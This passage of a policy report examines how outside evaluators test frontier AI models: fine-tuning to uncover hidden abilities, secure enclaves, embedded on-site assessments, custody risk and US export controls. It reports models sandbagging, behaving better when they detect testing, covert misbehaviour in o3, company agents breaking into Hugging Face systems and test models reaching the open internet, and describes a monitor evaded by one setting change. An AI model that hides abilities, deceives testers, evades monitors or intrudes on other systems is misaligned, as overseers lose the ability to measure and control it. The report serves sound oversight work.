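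The public model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version did better than human experts. The fine-tuned version still did worse than the experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. Training improved cybersecurity performance only a little, and every version failed on all five simulated networks without hints.

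Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Further training contributed much less than in Cedar's case, probably because gpt-oss wasn't hiding capabilities and had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning seems to reveal most when a model has been hiding capabilities, but an evaluator can't know beforehand whether it has.

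OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the reviewers as METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft of the study and unpublished details of the training data and methods, and had an hour to question the researchers. METR (2025) adds that the transcripts it saw came from o4-mini, a different model on which OpenAI had tried the method first. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

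The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented eight of those and partly addressed a ninth. Several of the recommendations below concern ProtocolQA, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols.

| Recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
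| Train on data more like ProtocolQA | Had another model insert errors into protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them |
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Reran models on a corrected version and added a similar test built from unpublished material |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported refusal rates and results for a version trained only not to refuse |
| Let the model make several attempts and keep the best, on all tests | Tried this on some tests but declined to do it on all, expecting little gain |
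| Remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for dangerous capability | Declined, saying that this would leave a major gap |
| Publish clear criteria for calling a model highly capable of harm | Explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish the criteria |

The last item was METR's main remaining concern. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them. METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard to raise the scores, but not what score would have counted as dangerous.

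Before publishing its account, METR removed a reference to differences between the early draft and the published paper. OpenAI had requested this because it treats its drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some evidence of how the study had changed during the review.

### What a second attempt would add

The review did improve the experiment. METR suspected that the training data was too unlike ProtocolQA, so OpenAI trained the model on closer material and still found it below expert level.

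Other doubts remained because only more training could settle them. Wallace and colleagues say that their datasets were small and their tools simple, and that they didn't restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. A reviewer can point out these gaps but would have to train another version to find out how much they matter. Reviewers also can't measure how much the result would vary between training runs, or find a method that neither they nor the developer has thought of. METR used the published paper to judge how OpenAI had followed up METR's urgent recommendations, so it relied on OpenAI's description of what the company had done.

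SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested a version that OpenAI had fine-tuned and found that it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. This was an independent measurement of OpenAI's variant, but because SecureBio had not made the variant itself, it could not show whether a better one was possible.

Reviewers can also get much closer to the evidence than they did for gpt-oss. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received an unredacted copy, a critique by Anthropic staff and written answers, and it interviewed key employees. Such access makes it harder for a developer to leave out an awkward fact, but it doesn't provide a second measurement.

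OpenAI's point that few outsiders could run such experiments has some merit. If an evaluator with a small budget fails to make the model dangerous, a well-funded attacker might still succeed. But if the evaluator gets a higher score than the developer did, the developer's estimate was too low, regardless of their budgets. That possibility makes outside attempts worthwhile even if they usually fail.

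### Independence, cost and another dangerous model

The main reason to let evaluators fine-tune is that otherwise the developer decides both how to train the variant and when to stop. An evaluator can take the developer's advice and still make those decisions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that OpenAI suggested ways to bring out the model's full ability while SecureBio kept control of its methodology. A developer and an evaluator could divide fine-tuning similarly, with the developer recommending the training settings and the evaluator choosing the data.

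The cost depends heavily on the type of fine-tuning. Most evaluators cannot afford a seven-figure training run, but training on a single demonstration needs far less computing power, which the evaluator can rent from the developer. Expertise is harder to obtain. The blue team had a stronger model to write its correct solutions, but an evaluator of the most capable model available may not have a stronger one. Human specialists would then have to write the solutions, and few people can do that for the hardest problems in virology or computer security.

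Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for one week in April 2026. A team of four can do eighty person-hours of work in two and a half working days, so a week might be enough to fine-tune one model on simple tests if the evaluator had its data ready. It's less likely to be enough for tasks in which the model uses tools, which the blue team never reached. Fine-tuning also leaves the evaluator less time for its other tests.

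A stronger objection for developers is the number of dangerous models this would create. If three evaluators each fine-tune one model for biology and another for hacking, they create six new variants, each possibly more dangerous than anything the developer made. All six stay on the developer's servers if the evaluators train through its service, but if they train on their own machines, three other organisations hold copies of the base model as well as the variants. OpenAI did not release the weights of the versions it made from gpt-oss, even though anyone could download the original. By training the model itself and inviting reviewers, it avoided creating extra variants, which is the best argument for that approach.

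The training data needs protection wherever the training happens. Government institutes may be unable to send the most relevant examples to a company. They could use harmless examples that exercise a similar skill, but Oak shows that this can fail, and it is unclear how similar the examples would have to be. Receiving the weights would let such an institute keep its examples secret, but securing the weights would be a much larger problem.

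### Apollo Research's argument for deeper access

Apollo Research has argued that evaluators should be allowed to fine-tune models, as part of a larger set of permissions. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, starts from the observation that models can often detect when they are being tested. If they behave better in tests than in ordinary use, evaluators will underestimate the danger.

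In a joint project with OpenAI, researchers edited the written reasoning of its o3 model. The model's rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages in which it considered whether it was being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. However, reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that it is aware of testing. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

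Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need at least the model's raw reasoning and internal activity, fine-tuning access, variants with reduced safeguards, and the relevant tools. It also says outside evaluators should be able to use any method the developer has for suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. More generally, it wants them to have access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that something else would work as well.

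The evidence supports reading and editing a model's internals well, but little of it concerns fine-tuning. Neither experiment required new training, and the best support for the request to fine-tune comes from the auditing game. Apollo Research tests models for developers, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. That doesn't count against its figures, which come partly from developers' own research.

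The main objection to its argument is that an evaluator with such access might reconstruct parts of the model, a security risk that Charnock and colleagues describe. Apollo Research replies that protected, isolated testing environments could make deeper access compatible with security, but leaves the technical details to future research. Fine-tuning through the developer's service is easier to defend, because the evaluator needs to see only the new model's outputs.

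OpenAI would have had difficulty meeting Apollo Research's standard with gpt-oss. Its own evaluators relied on fine-tuning, so outsiders should have had something equivalent unless OpenAI could show that a review served just as well. OpenAI cited a shortage of outside infrastructure, which is a good reason not to expect METR or SecureBio to run the experiment on their own machines, but a much weaker reason not to let them submit training data to OpenAI's machines.

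## Testing inside the developer's premises or in a sealed computer

A developer and an evaluator can protect their secrets from each other by putting the weights and the test material into a computer that neither of them can look inside. The developer can instead let the evaluator's staff work in its offices. Both arrangements give the evaluator deeper access without giving it a copy of the model.

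### How a secure enclave works

A company that runs an ordinary cloud computer can read the machine's memory. It could also run a different program from the one its customer asked for and send back false results. A secure enclave makes both very difficult.

A manufacturer such as Intel or AMD burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. An engineer who took out the memory would get only scrambled data. The temporary key disappears when the enclave stops. The chip also records the hash of each layer of software as it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. It then signs this record with its private key to produce the attestation. Anyone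 can check the signature against the manufacturer's published certificates.

A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the software is open source, and anyone can rebuild it from the published code and get the same fingerprint. The software must also have no hidden way in or out. If an administrator can still log in after the attestation, or if the approved program secretly copies data to another server, the encryption does not protect the data.

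In an evaluation, two organisations share an enclave and keep secrets from each other. With PySyft, an open-source tool made by the non-profit OpenMined, they proceed roughly like this:

1. One side rents the machine and starts the enclave. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special privilege.
2. Each side requests the attestation and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects.
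3. If necessary, they exchange mock versions of the model and the test, which have the right format but invented contents, so that each can write and debug its code.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads its questions and its own code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them, and shuts down.

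Sometimes the code is a trade secret too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. The code that runs a model is largely a series of standard mathematical operations, so an evaluator can know that every operation is harmless without knowing how the developer has combined them.

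### From GPT-2 to Gemini

OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic tested an enclave in 2024, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of its own models. AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions and answers, in place of its secret tests. The trial used Microsoft's cloud and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) able to work as part of an enclave.

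The set-up would have hidden the five rows from Anthropic and the weights from AISI, but neither was secret. Beers and Toner (2025) point out in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code. The researcher who proposed the test could see the model's full architecture.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The participants spent almost all their time agreeing on the test, which had five questions and used a model that anyone could download.

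Beers and Toner say only that the evaluation ran in "under two hours". They considered the foundational research problems solved and thought that larger models would need mainly engineering. They were writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists among its early funders and supporters. OpenMined's own researchers were more cautious in 2024, warning that when a model runs on many GPUs, the timing of messages between them might reveal proprietary information, and that this still needed research.

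The next trial involved real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that outsiders tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, the auditing institute that worked with Apollo Research, used questions from the industry consortium MLCommons that no model had processed before. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. The enclave hid the questions and answers from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

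Trask and colleagues disclose gaps in the protection. Running Gemini with only open-source components would have taken more engineering than the project could manage, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or restrict it to an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same fingerprint, because Google uses private signing keys to build it. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

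Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the software. People usually trust an enclave because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to defeat it. That is much less reassuring when the cloud company also owns the model under test. AVERI had better protection than a promise not to keep logs, but it still had to place considerable trust in Google.

The model was probably also small by frontier standards, because the machine had only one H100 with 80 GB of memory. That is enough for about 40 billion parameters at two bytes each, with no memory left for computation. Trask and colleagues describe the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, not as a helpful-only version, so the pilot probably didn't involve an elicited variant.

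### Larger models and deeper tests

*Attestable Audits* (June 2025), which presents a similar scheme built on Amazon's cloud, listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit on model size. A year later, Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1 in confidential mode on eight NVIDIA H200s. This open-weight model has about 744 billion parameters, so its weights would fill about 744 GB at one byte per parameter. The account comes from *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) by McCann-Sayles and Verma, who work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used.

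Pour Demain also recorded the model's internal activity with vllm-lens, an open-source tool from AISI. Confidential mode made GLM-5.1 take 6.7% longer in ordinary use and 33.4% longer with vllm-lens attached. The machine encrypts everything that passes between its main processor and its GPUs. Normally the GPUs replay a recorded sequence of operations and exchange few messages with the processor, but vllm-lens has to copy data at each layer, so it turns this replay off and greatly increases the number of messages. An evaluator could probably accept a third more running time for most tests, and better-designed software may reduce the delay.

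A frontier-size model has run in an enclave, but its weights were already public. The only trial described here with secret weights used a single GPU.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a design for evaluating secret models. Evaluators would study a model's internals through a standard interface that returns measurements but not raw parameters. A controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. The paper describes three ways to distribute trust between the parties, in the hope that more developers will accept one. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but the measuring interface has yet to be built and tested.

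None of these accounts describes fine-tuning inside an enclave, although an enclave would suit it well. A government institute could upload training examples that it cannot show to a company, train the model inside the enclave and query the new variant, all without the developer seeing any of it. Shutting down the enclave would erase the key to its memory, so any adapter that had never left would become unreadable.

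Training needs more memory than running a model. Both sides would have to approve the training code and would need a way to distinguish authorised training from tampering. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop at once if a model tried to change its own weights, but fine-tuning also changes what the model computes. The developer would have to accept that someone might create a more dangerous version of its model on a machine it could not inspect.

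### How much can leave

A limit on output makes it harder to steal weights from an enclave. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the enclave lets out 100 MB a day, the weights fill 1 TB and an adapter fills 1 GB. The time needed to remove each is:

- Weights: 1,000,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per day = 10,000 days, or about 27 years.
- Adapter: 1,000 MB ÷ 100 MB per day = 10 days.

By the time a thief had copied out all the weights at that rate, the model would be very old. The thief could copy out the adapter during a normal evaluation, but it would be useless without the base model, which would still be in the enclave. If the base model is open-weight, the thief could download it and would only need to steal the adapter.

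A thief could cut the time needed to remove the weights from 27 years to 2,500 days by storing each parameter in a quarter of the space, with some loss of quality. Using ten accounts with separate limits would cut it further, to 250 days. The limit should therefore apply to the model as a whole, not to each user.

The 100 MB limit would hardly affect an evaluator who only wants transcripts, since 100 MB holds well over ten million words of English. But it would seriously hinder study of the model's internal activity. If a layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for each piece of text, each record takes up 16 kB, and only 6,250 records fit in 100 MB. The evaluator would have to do most of the analysis inside the enclave and take out summaries.

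The limit also doesn't protect small secrets. Instructions for making a nerve agent, or for getting past a classifier, might fit in a few kilobytes. Someone would have to inspect the outputs to stop these from leaving, and the evaluator might object if the inspector worked for the developer. A filter inside the enclave could inspect the outputs instead, but both sides would have to trust it.

### What an enclave cannot guarantee

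Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclave hardware. *Attestable Audits* cites work on active attacks, side channels (where an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing), and memory aliasing (where two addresses lead to the same memory). Because the attestation covers the firmware, users can refuse machines with a known flaw. But this helps only after someone has reported the flaw, and it can't recover weights that a thief has already copied.

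Many such attacks require control of the machine, so the risk falls largely on the party that does not host the enclave, whether that is the evaluator with its questions or the developer with its weights. The developer's premises are usually the better place, because an evaluator can write new questions after a leak, but a developer cannot make stolen weights secret again. A government institute whose questions reveal classified knowledge might reasonably disagree.

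Approving code in advance also makes it hard to explore, because an evaluator often doesn't know what to try next until it has seen the last result. In 2024, the steps other than transfer and running took about 27 minutes in total. If each new attempt took that long to approve, forty attempts would require 18 hours of meetings. Trask and colleagues now consider legal agreements and code review a greater obstacle than computing costs.

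The two sides could avoid most of these meetings by approving one program that accepts any question. The evaluator could then change its prompts freely, though a new training method or a new way of reading the model's internals might still need approval. Agents are harder to test this way because their commands have to take effect somewhere, so the evaluator would have to put its mock network inside the enclave or let the commands leave it. The trials with GPT-2 and Gemini used only written questions.

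If attestation includes a fingerprint of the weights, an evaluator can confirm that the developer used the same file throughout. Advocates sometimes claim more. McCann-Sayles and Verma, for example, say that attestation lets auditors know they are testing the correct weights. The evaluator would need similar evidence from the public service to know that customers receive the same file, and a helpful-only variant has no public service to compare it with. Attestation also cannot show whether the developer removed the variant's refusals well or whether the model is sandbagging.

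Finally, hiding the evaluator's questions from the developer also hides misuse. If someone with stolen credentials asked a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, the enclave's host could still switch the model off, but would need some other reason to suspect a problem.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment makes exploration much easier, because evaluators can ask the people who built the system about surprising results. GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, published a detailed proposal in September 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The proposal would give outside evaluators access comparable to that of the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as intended.

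Letting evaluators into the building could improve security, because remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and their own networks may be poorly protected. Charnock and colleagues note that stolen keys can remain valid for months. This is especially dangerous if a key gives access to fine-tuning or to the model's internals. On site, the developer can provide the laptops, restrict evaluators to certain rooms and check what they take away. European Central Bank inspectors similarly work in lockable offices at the banks they examine, with read-only access to the systems they need. In American patent cases, experts inspect source code on secured computers and leave without a copy.

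On-site work reduces the risk from stolen credentials, but evaluators may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or see a training method that a rival would value. Charnock and colleagues accept that this increases the risk to intellectual property. They suggest keeping evaluators away from unrelated work and making them wait before joining a competitor. They argue that an evaluator under strict enough rules might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to move to a competitor immediately.

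The paper examines seven questions that a developer and an evaluator would have to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of the company's internal AI agents; those agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
| How should they gather information? | Use internal systems, question staff, read documents | All three, with reasons for any refusal |
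| How long should they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuous presence | Continuous presence |
| When should they carry out reviews? | When the developer chooses, regularly, after certain events, unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What should the contract cover? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
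| What should they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, a detailed report | Detailed reports at least quarterly, with narrow redactions |
| Who should deal with serious concerns? | No set person, a senior safety employee, an oversight body, a government body | The senior employee, then the board or similar body; eventually government if those fail |

Charnock and colleagues wrote mainly about risks from AI that developers use internally. They left out pre-release tests of finished models, because an endpoint is typically enough for those. The auditing game with password-locked models suggests that an endpoint without fine-tuning isn't always enough to find dangerous abilities. Embedded evaluators could use internal and pre-release models, and one technique in the proposal involves fine-tuning a partly trained model on invented documents. In principle, they could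 train a variant on the developer's machines, study the results with its staff and train a better one the same day. The weights and the variants would never leave the developer's systems.

### From pledges to practice

METR carried out the first embedded assessment at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the company's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing a single setting caused the software to mislabel an agent's traffic, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

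METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating an incident in which the company's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Although the investigators worked on site, they did not have an employee's access, and could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

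In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an outside team with ongoing access. He promised the team desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues also report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support, which is much weaker than a commitment.

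On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its assessments without approval, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

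At OpenAI, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing the internal system that monitors for misaligned behaviour. METR announced on 22 October that the two had found several new vulnerabilities. The engagement was longer than the one in the summer but still covered a fixed period. Altman's pledge, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, concerned the level of access and did not specify a permanent team.

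These engagements focused on monitoring systems and the behaviour of agents during an incident rather than on testing a variant without safeguards, and the accounts of them don't mention fine-tuning. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and according to Infobae only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, which often needs helpful-only models for its biological tests, is in the lowest. It does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval before publishing. The evaluators for whom custody of elicited variants matters most have therefore not yet received embedded access.

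### Independence under the developer's roof

An evaluator who spends months beside a developer's staff may start to share their assumptions and may hope to work for the company one day. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest and delaying any move to the developer or a competitor. But each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems, and restrictions on future jobs could discourage some of the few people with the right expertise. The evaluator's colleagues elsewhere could review the findings instead, though they would know less about the company.

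METR's *Featured Research* page states that METR does not accept payment for this work, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). METR needs that access to do its job, so a developer could put pressure on it even without paying it.

The right to publish offers some protection. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. Anthropic has narrower redaction rights, which make it harder to suppress an unfavourable finding. But the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could still end it or decline to renew it. An evaluator can disclose such a decision in a published report but can't reverse it. The contract also needs to specify who is liable if an embedded evaluator causes harm.

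Six people may be too few for the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that they would struggle just to keep up with Anthropic's internal documents while designing their own tests. Six isn't obviously a small number, since American nuclear regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each plant, but a reactor changes far more slowly than an AI company's models and tools.

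Evaluators who work inside the company also have a harder time keeping their test material secret. A developer can monitor the laptops it provides, and Charnock and colleagues recommend logging what evaluators do. Such monitoring protects the weights, but a government institute could not safely put classified questions or training examples on a monitored laptop.

An enclave at the developer's premises could meet this need. The institute's staff could explore the model openly with harmless material, develop a method with help from the developer's engineers and agree on the code. They could then run that code on the classified material inside the enclave. Most of the exploration would be done before the code was fixed, and the developer would not need to see the most sensitive examples. None of these trials combined the two approaches.

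## How access spreads across organisations and countries

Enclaves and embedded assessments keep the weights under the developer's control, but neither limits how many organisations can use a variant. GPT-5 had nine outside evaluators, so at least ten organisations, including OpenAI, had access to some version of it. Each evaluator may also use contractors and a cloud company, and a government may want the results.

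### Counting the holders

A holder is any organisation that has a copy of a variant's weights or credentials to query it. The developer can revoke credentials if they leak, but nobody can recall leaked weights.

Suppose a developer makes a helpful-only model and opens one account for a government institute and another for a private evaluator. Several other organisations may then have some hold on the variant:

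| Organisation | What it may have | What the developer can do after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company that hosts the developer's servers | The machines that store the weights | Move the model elsewhere, but not recover a stolen copy |
| Government institute | Credentials | Close the account |
| Private evaluator | Credentials | Close the account |
| Evaluator's contractor | The evaluator's credentials, or only the evaluation environment | Close the evaluator's account, which also stops the evaluator's work |
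| Partner government | Results, or credentials that the institute has passed on | Close the institute's account, but not recall the results |

The contractor and the partner government are easy to overlook because the developer's records may show one customer when several organisations use the same account.

The number of authorised holders is growing too. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can use model checkpoints, source code and training data when an evaluation needs them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the six companies that signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House in September have also agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 to monitor model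 safety. An auditor that tests the models, rather than only checking internal controls, might ask for an elicited variant.

Companies that do no testing can also hold such variants. Anthropic provides its Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. Anthropic didn't make it for evaluators, but it presents much the same custody problem as a variant made for testing. The US government also has a "trusted partner" programme that gives companies advanced models before their public release, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after.

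### What more holders do to the risk

If n holders each have an independent chance p of losing a variant in a year, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses invented values for p.

| Holders | Calculation | Chance of at least one loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One at 1% | 1 − 0.99 | 1% |
| Ten at 1% | 1 − 0.99^10 | about 9.6% |
| Nine at 1% and one at 5% | 1 − 0.99^9 × 0.95 | about 13.2% |
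| The same nine without the weak one | 1 − 0.99^9 | about 8.6% |

Removing the weak holder lowers the risk from 13.2% to 8.6%. The developer would have to remove five of the nine careful holders to achieve about the same reduction. It therefore makes sense to examine the worst-protected organisation before debating the number of organisations.

The length of access matters as much as the number of accounts or copies. If the risk is constant through the year, ten accounts that close after four weeks have a combined chance of loss of about 0.8%, while ten copies of the weights kept for three years have a combined chance of about 26%. Losing a copy is also much worse than losing an account, so these percentages understate the difference in risk.

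Holders that share a supplier do not have independent risks. Suppose ten holders each have a 1% chance of losing the variant, and half of that risk comes from a cloud company they all use. The cloud company has a 0.5% chance of a breach that exposes all ten, and each holder has a separate 0.5% chance of its own. The chance of at least one loss is about 5.4%, compared with 9.6% if the holders were independent, but all ten are much more likely to lose the variant together.

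This is an improvement for weights, because a thief needs only one copy. It may not be for accounts, since the developer might have to cut off every evaluator at once. The calculation also holds only if the shared supplier replaces some of each holder's own risk. If the supplier just adds another way in, it counts as an eleventh holder, and its own 1% risk raises the total risk to about 10.5%.

A supplier of evaluation environments can also repeat one mistake across many tests. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that Anthropic found four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet, and that the same outside partner had built all four evaluations.

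These figures show how risk accumulates, but they don't estimate the risk of any real arrangement. An estimate would need a record of how often evaluators lose control of models, including losses that nobody noticed. Real attackers also choose their targets. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a variant would probably try the weakest holder first and use what it learned there against the others. Finally, the formula counts an hour's misuse of a password as one loss, the same as the theft of a copy of the weights.

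### Weights in government hands and a leak through a vendor

Official descriptions of government testing rarely make clear whether an institute has held the weights of a closed model. CAISI's announcement about the variants it receives could refer to either files of weights or accounts for querying the models. British ministers and Anthropic say that AISI has had "access" to models or has tested them, which it could have done through an endpoint. AISI could not see all of Astra's reasoning, which suggests that it was querying a model on OpenAI's servers. Open-weight models are different because a government can download them like anyone else.

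The evidence of a problem at an outside vendor is firmer. In April 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment. It had detected no breach beyond that environment, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

The details come from Bloomberg, which cited a person familiar with the matter, and are relayed by Fortune (2026). One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. Hackers had obtained that information from Mercor, a start-up that helps companies train AI. The group reportedly hadn't used Mythos for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously since its release and still had access when Bloomberg published the story.

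If that account is right, the group needed both a contractor's access and a leak from an unrelated supplier. A calculation that treats holders as independent would miss that combination. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone stole the weights, so Anthropic could shut the group out by revoking its access, but only after it found out which access the group was using.

### Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

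AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing in April 2026, according to a New York Times article in The Indian Express. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A week later, a British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to both before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

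On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

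The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and later said that every model in its own tests, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. It also said that CAISI had examined the safeguards and found them extremely strong.

Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the American law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the episode the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The firm warns that a company may also have to control indirect access, for instance when a foreign employee or contractor uses an internal tool that sends requests to the model. Lawyers call some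 such cases "deemed exports", because giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as exporting it even if it never leaves the country.

This can divide an evaluation team by nationality. An American non-profit with one Canadian researcher would have had to deny that researcher access to the account and any connected software. The leader of AISI's red team is American, so under the order as Anthropic described it, he could arguably have kept his access while his British colleagues lost theirs. Anthropic's complete shutdown made these differences irrelevant in June, but a later order might not lead to a complete shutdown.

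According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June. Anthropic promised designated US agencies earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. In a letter seen by Reuters and quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had also agreed to work with the government on future model releases. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence but was still consulting the government about which foreign partners could use Mythos 5.

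Other developers were under similar pressure. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners.

### Britain's missing model

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again for approved partners only, and AISI didn't get access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

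Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had pre-release access to some of the most capable models and had tested Astra before its launch, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the company or the government had decided to exclude foreign testers.

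On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to the summary in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

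OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, and Anthropic declined to comment to Politico. The British government stressed publicly that AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. Bloomberg's article, reprinted by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, called the request a change of US policy, which conflicts with the American official's description.

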